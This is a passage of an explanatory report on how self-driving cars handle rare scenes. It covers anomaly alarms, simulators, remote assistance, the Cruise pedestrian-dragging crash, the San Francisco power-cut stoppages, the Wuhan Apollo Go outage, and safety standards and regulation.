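The same researchers compared driving models with the general-purpose models they were built on and found that training for driving had reduced accuracy on these questions by 2 to 34 percentage points. This weakens the case for borrowing general knowledge from the web, because a model may lose some of that knowledge while learning to drive. Models that answered well did not plan better paths when the researchers described a change to the scene, such as supposing that the light had been red. Most either overreacted or kept to their original path.

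Researchers are trying to train models so that their stated reasons match the paths they choose. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) proposes rewarding a model for reasons that make it more confident in its own path than reasons for a different manoeuvre would. A model could still earn that reward if its reasons and path were consistent with each other but both wrong. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) attributes the mismatch to explanations written after the drive, and instead takes them from a rule-based planner's internal record of the constraints that determined the path. Those reasons reflect how the path was chosen, but they are no better than the planner's rules. Autoware's planner, for example, was following a clear rule when it refused to pass two cardboard boxes.

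### A slow model that watches a fast one

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a language model without having it drive the car. An ordinary system drives while a quick check looks for anything unusual. If the check finds something, a slower language model assesses whether it matters.

The quick check converts a description of the scene into an embedding, *e*, and compares it with the embeddings *e*ᵢ of ordinary scenes recorded earlier. In its simplest form, the score is:

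anomaly score = −max over *i* of cos(*e*, *e*ᵢ)

Two similar scenes have a cosine close to 1, and the score is high when no scene on record resembles the current one. The system raises an alarm when a scene scores higher than 95% of the ordinary ones. While the language model is running, the planner allows only movements that keep every emergency option available, which usually means slowing down. In 500 simulated drone flights, this planner always reached the emergency landing area that the language model chose. A planner that began planning an escape only after the language model had finished did so in 15% of flights.

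For driving, Sinha and colleagues tested only the alarm, using simulated scenes based on known failures, such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. The best version caught 95% of the anomalies with false alarms in 5% of normal scenes, but the simulator gave it a perfect list of objects. A version that worked directly from images did nearly as well until the researchers removed the test routes from its stored scenes. Its false alarms then rose from 5% to 57%, because it treated unfamiliar streets as anomalies. A robotaxi company that moved into a new city would have the same problem.

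The second opinion reduces false alarms, but perhaps not by enough. In the earlier example, where one scene in 10,000 was anomalous, an alarm that caught 95% of anomalies and went off in 5% of normal scenes was right about 0.2% of the time. In a separate test on aircraft scenes, the language model GPT-4 recognised 89% of the dangerous anomalies and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. If it did equally well on the road, about 1.7% of the alarms it confirmed would be right, slightly below the 2% needed to justify braking.

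GPT-4 also took an average of 19 seconds to answer over a network, during which a car at 30 mph would travel 250 m. This delay is much less of an obstacle now that a model like Alpamayo-R1 can write a short explanation in 70 ms on a single graphics card. Waymo's separate component for interpreting rare scenes resembles this arrangement, but the company does not appear to have published the component's speed or false-alarm rate.

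### Finding and inventing rare events

Even a huge collection of ordinary driving contains few examples of any one oddity. The largest dataset used for EMMA covered 203,117 hours, or about 5 million miles at an average of 25 mph. Something that happens once in a million miles would occur about five times. EMMA used one moment from each 30-second clip, so if the oddity was in view for ten seconds each time, the model would receive fewer than two examples on average.

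Companies therefore search for rare events, as Waymo did for WOD-E2E. In June 2021 Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described 221 triggers that made customers' cars save a clip, such as a disagreement between camera and radar. Triggers work best when the software or the driver reacts to something. If a car narrowly missed a chain that the software hadn't detected and the driver hadn't seen, it might not save a clip.

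A learned simulator can produce events that no car has recorded. Waymo (2026) introduced one, the Waymo World Model, in February. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied set of videos to generate interactive scenes. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data that matches each scene. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and traffic, or replay a real drive with the car taking a different route. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it.

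Traditional simulators "are constrained by the on-road data they collect", a Waymo spokeswoman told TTNews. Waymo's new simulator still needs someone to request the right scene, and its lidar data for an elephant may be wrong in ways that nobody can check against a recording. Even if a simulated flood is realistic, the car must still learn how to respond. Two months after Waymo showed a simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac, one of its cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio. The company has not said whether that car's software had practised on simulated floods.

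Waymo's announcement gives no figures for how much simulated practice improves driving. To find out, engineers could train one version of the software with generated floods and animals and another without them, then test both on real recordings of other unusual things, such as chains and towed trees. Better results on generated floods would show only that the software had learned about generated floods. No robotaxi company appears to have published this comparison.

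Self-play, a different method, provides some evidence that simulated practice carries over. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a planner entirely in simulation, where copies of it drove 1.6 billion km among one another. It then beat earlier planners on three benchmarks, including recorded real traffic, although it had never trained on human driving. But the planner received the positions of other road users instead of sensor data, and the benchmarks consist mostly of ordinary traffic. SimLingo's drop on the changed routes in Fail2Drive showed that strange objects are harder.

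### Will more data exhaust the long tail?

Developers broadly agree that cars should learn to handle rare events from more experience, but they differ on where to get it. Wayve, a British company, argued in *Reimagining an Autonomous Vehicle* (2021) that the industry should rethink its decade-old designs and build cars that learn to drive from data. Elon Musk wrote in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would need roughly 10 billion miles of training data because real driving includes so many different rare situations. Waymo argued in February 2026 that computer-generated worlds can prepare a car for events before it meets them on the road.

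The best-known sceptics made their case earlier. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, wrote in June 2018 that fully driverless cars would come much later than the industry and the press expected, because real streets are full of awkward cases. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that deep-learning systems do badly with anything far from their training data, citing a Tesla that failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to NHTSA, argued in July 2023 that estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgement under uncertainty, and that AI in cars does not understand a situation as a person would.

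Some arithmetic shows why mileage alone is unlikely to be enough. Suppose we rank every kind of oddity from the most common to the rarest, and the frequency of the *k*th kind is proportional to 1/*k*^*s*, with *s* greater than 1. After a fleet has recorded *n* oddities, the chance that the next one is of a new kind shrinks roughly as:

*n*^−(1 − 1/*s*)

Reducing that chance to a tenth takes 100 times as much data if *s* is 2, and 1,000 times as much if *s* is 1.5. Nobody appears to have measured *s* for driving, but on this model no mileage, 10 billion or otherwise, reaches the end of the tail.

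The formula counts new kinds of event, though, and a car may handle a new kind correctly. If learning about chains also teaches a model about ropes and cables, it needs far fewer examples. The dispute is about how well learning carries over from one kind of event to another, which the usual scaling experiments hardly measure. Hwang and colleagues found that EMMA was still improving when trained on all 24 million examples. NVIDIA cut its planning error from 1.016 m to 0.880 m by increasing the training clips from 100,000 to 500,000, but the next fourfold increase lowered it only to 0.874 m. NVIDIA used a small model and a fixed amount of training, so a larger model might have gained more. Both experiments measured average driving performance, which rare events barely affect.

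Several results since 2025 support the developers' case. Written reasons helped Alpamayo-R1 most in hard scenes, and in Fail2Drive some learned behaviour, such as slowing down, carried over well to new objects. Waymo also achieved its low injury rate on city streets without having solved the long tail of rare situations.

The evidence on judgement favours the sceptics. The strongest models in Fail2Drive drove into walls, the direction Alpamayo-1.5 stated did not predict where it would steer, and written signs can mislead models that read text. Waymo's cars were still entering closed freeway lanes nine months after the company announced its simulator. The claim that larger models will learn to handle any new situation still rests mainly on extrapolation, though this evidence does not prove that they will fail.

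## What should a car do when it does not understand the scene?

However well engineers train a self-driving car, it will sometimes meet a scene that its software can't interpret. An alarm for unfamiliar input can at best detect this, so the car also needs a fallback for when it can't continue normally. It has four main choices: continue cautiously, ask a remote operator for help, pull over, or stop where it is.

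Continuing cautiously keeps traffic moving and gives the sensors more time, but the Waymo car in San Antonio slowed for floodwater and then drove into it. Asking a person helps only if the answer is quick and correct, and in Austin a remote agent gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about a school bus. Stopping in the lane requires the least understanding of the scene, but it can block an ambulance or cause a rear-end collision. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car has to drive farther through a scene it does not understand.

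A fallback should bring the car to what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is misleading, because SAE's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if some other action might have been safer.

### The pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

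Cruise (2024) released a report on the crash that it had commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent, which traced the car's second movement to two errors. First, the software had an inaccurate position for the woman, so it concluded that something had hit the side of the car and chose to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Second, the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so although the car was already in it, the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. If the software had avoided just one of these errors, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

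Koopman's timeline, assembled from the two reports, shows how little time anyone had to intervene. The car moved off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph, with the woman's legs in view of a side camera throughout. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. It stopped early because a wheel was slipping against her body, which the software registered as a problem with the car's own movement. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

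Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without approval from the remote staff. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists waiting for remote confirmation among the measures that could have prevented the dragging. The software could have followed this rule without recognising a pedestrian. According to Exponent, Cruise's software already responded to a collision with anything other than a vehicle as if it had hit a person. The drawback is that the car would have blocked a lane while the staff checked the scene.

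The first impact is harder to judge. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the woman by braking 0.78 seconds before it hit her, when she had just landed in its lane. Instead it sped up slightly and began braking about half a second later. But Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, so the first impact was probably not a brittle failure by the definition used here. The second movement was a brittle failure, because Exponent wrote that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

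### What remote staff may decide

The car usually initiates remote assistance. At Waymo, the software sends a question when a situation is ambiguous, and a dispatch system assigns it to an agent trained for that kind of question. The agent might confirm what the car has detected or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car's software keeps driving and can reject the advice. Waymo says most questions become moot before an agent answers, for instance because the obstacle moves.

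These details come from companies' letters to Edward Markey, a US senator who asked seven of them about remote assistance in February 2026. His office published the letters and summarised the answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest a path | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from the Philippines |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive the car at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
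| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | Up to 333 ms |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| May Mobility | Make proposals, without overriding the car | 100 to 140 ms, up to 500 ms |

Waymo also has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company said in February that it had used the tool only in training.

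Markey's office treats the differences in delay as a serious risk. They would be one if staff were steering at speed, since a car at 30 mph travels about 3.4 m in 250 ms. Delay matters much less when staff are advising a car that is stationary or barely moving, which Motional says is the case in most of its sessions. The wait for an available agent can be far longer than the connection delay.

Wrong answers are a bigger problem, and the companies' main safeguard only partly addresses them. All seven say their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors and reject one that would hit a cyclist. But if it requests help because it can't tell whether a school bus has its signals on, it has little to check the answer against. That may be why the car in Austin followed the agent's mistake.

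Waymo told Markey that it has about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That may be plenty on an ordinary day, but outsiders can't judge because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the number of requests is a poor measure of how well the cars drive. That number would still help show how much spare capacity the company has when many cars need help at once.

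### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they cross, a precaution Waymo introduced when its fleet was small. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited at intersections that were already congested.

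Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services, that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it. Some of the stops had ordinary causes such as congestion, so fewer than 1,593 were due to dark signals.

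According to Waymo, the cars coped well for the first few hours. Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. At about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, firefighters at the substation where the power cut began had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. The filing doesn't explain why the car was in the way.

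Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had already failed on June 8, 2025, when five calls produced no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

SFMTA acknowledges that its records are incomplete and that it is hard to separate the effects of stranded cars from those of the power cut. Some incidents are probably missing because crews had more urgent work than reporting them. Even so, the ambulance and fire cases show that a car waiting cautiously can endanger people who are nowhere near it.

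Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He is right that each car apparently did what Waymo had designed it to do, but Waymo's choice to have the cars wait indefinitely for an answer was part of the problem.

### When requests arrive faster than answers

A small excess of requests is enough to cause long delays. While staff are fully occupied:

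backlog = (requests per minute − answers per minute) × minutes

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 agents answer questions about dark signals and each answer takes 30 seconds. Together they can answer 40 requests a minute. At 38 requests a minute, most cars get an answer quickly. At 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 300 / 40 = 7.5 minutes.

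The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests then fall to 30 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 10 a minute and takes another half-hour to clear. This could help explain why the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. A real backlog would grow more slowly as it got longer, because waiting cars don't send new requests, but by then much of the fleet would be stationary.

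A long queue also changes whether the question is worth asking. Let *r* be the reduction in the chance of a crash that an answer brings, *M* the harm from a crash, *b* the harm from blocking the road for a minute, and *t* the wait in minutes. Asking is worthwhile when

*r* × *M* > *b* × *t*

Waiting 5 seconds for an answer is worthwhile even if the answer seldom changes what the car does. A wait of 7.5 minutes is 90 times as long, so the answer has to prevent at least 90 times as much harm to justify it. Each minute of waiting also does more harm as more cars block the same streets. When the wait is that long, a car that is already fairly sure the signal is dark should treat the intersection as a four-way stop and go when its turn comes.

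Waymo's staff can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests for help. A sudden rise in questions about dark traffic lights also triggers an internal alert. The first change depends on the cars being right more often without help, and Waymo has published no figures on whether they are.

Some of the stranded cars also blocked each other. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that staff may have to free cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

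### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports that some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and that passengers were stuck for up to two hours.

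Police said nobody was hurt, according to Caixin Global (2026). But Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions online videos of other vehicles rear-ending stationary robotaxis.

The cars in San Francisco were responding to an outside event, whereas the cause in Wuhan seems to have been inside Baidu's own system. No technical explanation appears to be public. If the Wuhan cars all relied on one service that failed, each may have followed a fallback that was reasonable for a single car. Police can quickly deal with the hazard of one car stopped on an elevated road, but not with 100 of them.

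China's response to the fault extended beyond Baidu. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) says the government stopped issuing new licences for level 4 cars and ordered safety reviews. The suspension halted expansion by Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, whose cars had not stopped in Wuhan.

### Limiting where and when cars drive

A company can avoid some of these decisions by keeping its cars away from scenes they handle badly. Waymo has done this for roads at risk of flooding and for freeways. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available if necessary. In the queue example, taking a fifth of the cars off the affected streets at the start would cut requests from 50 a minute to 40, and no backlog would form.

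The main weakness of such limits is that they can come too late. A company can plan for a storm, but a power cut starts when cars are already on the road. Suspending the service stops new trips, but every car still has to drive through intersections where the traffic lights are out to reach a parking place or depot.

Limits also reduce safety if people drive instead. Based on Waymo's crash figures, suspending its whole fleet for a week, or about four million miles, could lead to about 12 more injury crashes if people drove all those miles. The real number would be lower because some of those miles are driven without passengers. Limiting service in one district for one evening adds very little risk by comparison, though passengers may still find it inconvenient when they most need a ride.

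San Francisco's emergency services already message companies to ask them to avoid an area. During the fire on December 20, the city sent two such messages within five minutes, but a Waymo car still blocked a fire crew. At a city hearing in March 2026, officials asked Waymo to connect these messages directly to its software. Its representative would not commit and had no figures for extra staff to handle surges, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*. Waymo apologised for the disruption and agreed with the city that emergency crews too often have to move its cars, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. The mayor later asked the state for tighter rules. By then, a city supervisor was seeking an explanation for another traffic breakdown, on July 4, KQED reports.

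### What the standards require

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise crash, so the dragging is the kind of event the standard covers. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer has to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios. It also has to search for unknown ones, through testing and monitoring, until it can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard doesn't require the developer to find every hazard, but the developer has to choose and justify its own target for acceptable risk.

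UL 4600, a 2020 American standard that Koopman helped write, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. An independent assessor reviews the case, and the company must keep testing the argument after launch by tracking measurements that would reveal a false assumption. For example, a company might assume that remote staff always answer within a minute. On December 20, counting waits longer than a minute would have shown by early evening that this assumption was false.

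No federal rule requires a robotaxi company to follow either standard, and neither sets a maximum crash rate. An assessor can check whether a company has looked for unknown hazards, how it searched, and whether it acted on what it found, but not whether the search found everything. A new software release may also weaken evidence that was sound when the assessor read it, as Cruise's January 2023 release did.

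### California's new powers

In 2023, California's DMV had few options between a request and a complete ban. After a Cruise car collided with a fire truck that August, the DMV asked the company to scale back. After the dragging in October, it suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars anywhere in the state. Rules that took effect in 2026 let the DMV restrict part of a service instead, for instance by limiting how many cars operate, or where, how fast or in what weather they drive. The freeway ban on Waymo was one such restriction.

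Since July 2026, emergency officials in California have also been able to order a company to keep its cars out of an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. It must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Regulators can measure compliance with both requirements, and the city's record of calls on hold suggests that they address a real weakness. But a car stuck behind others at a dark intersection may receive the order and still be unable to move.

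Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, wants regulators to control how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Senator Markey's office announced that he plans a bill covering where remote staff work, their qualifications, connection delays, and reporting. The announcement doesn't mention minimum staffing for emergencies, which would have mattered more on December 20 than a faster connection.

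Regulators also need to know what happened to set restrictions. Waymo voluntarily disclosed its stoppage figures for the power cut, but it still generally claims that such data is confidential. SFMTA therefore doesn't know where the 1,593 stops were or how long each one lasted, and it has asked the state to make this information public.

Cruise withheld a more serious fact, that its car had dragged the woman. More than 100 employees had been told this by the time Cruise staff met officials on October 3, 2023. At those meetings, the staff played a video, or tried to, and left officials to notice the dragging for themselves. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to deceive them, but the law firm was working for Cruise and its parent company and did not interview the officials.

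SFMTA has also asked the state to require companies to rehearse emergencies with local agencies, on paper and, where a city requests it, on the road. Agencies could then measure how quickly a company answers its hotline and clears a street, rather than rely on the company's account. But the rehearsals would cover only emergencies that planners had thought of.
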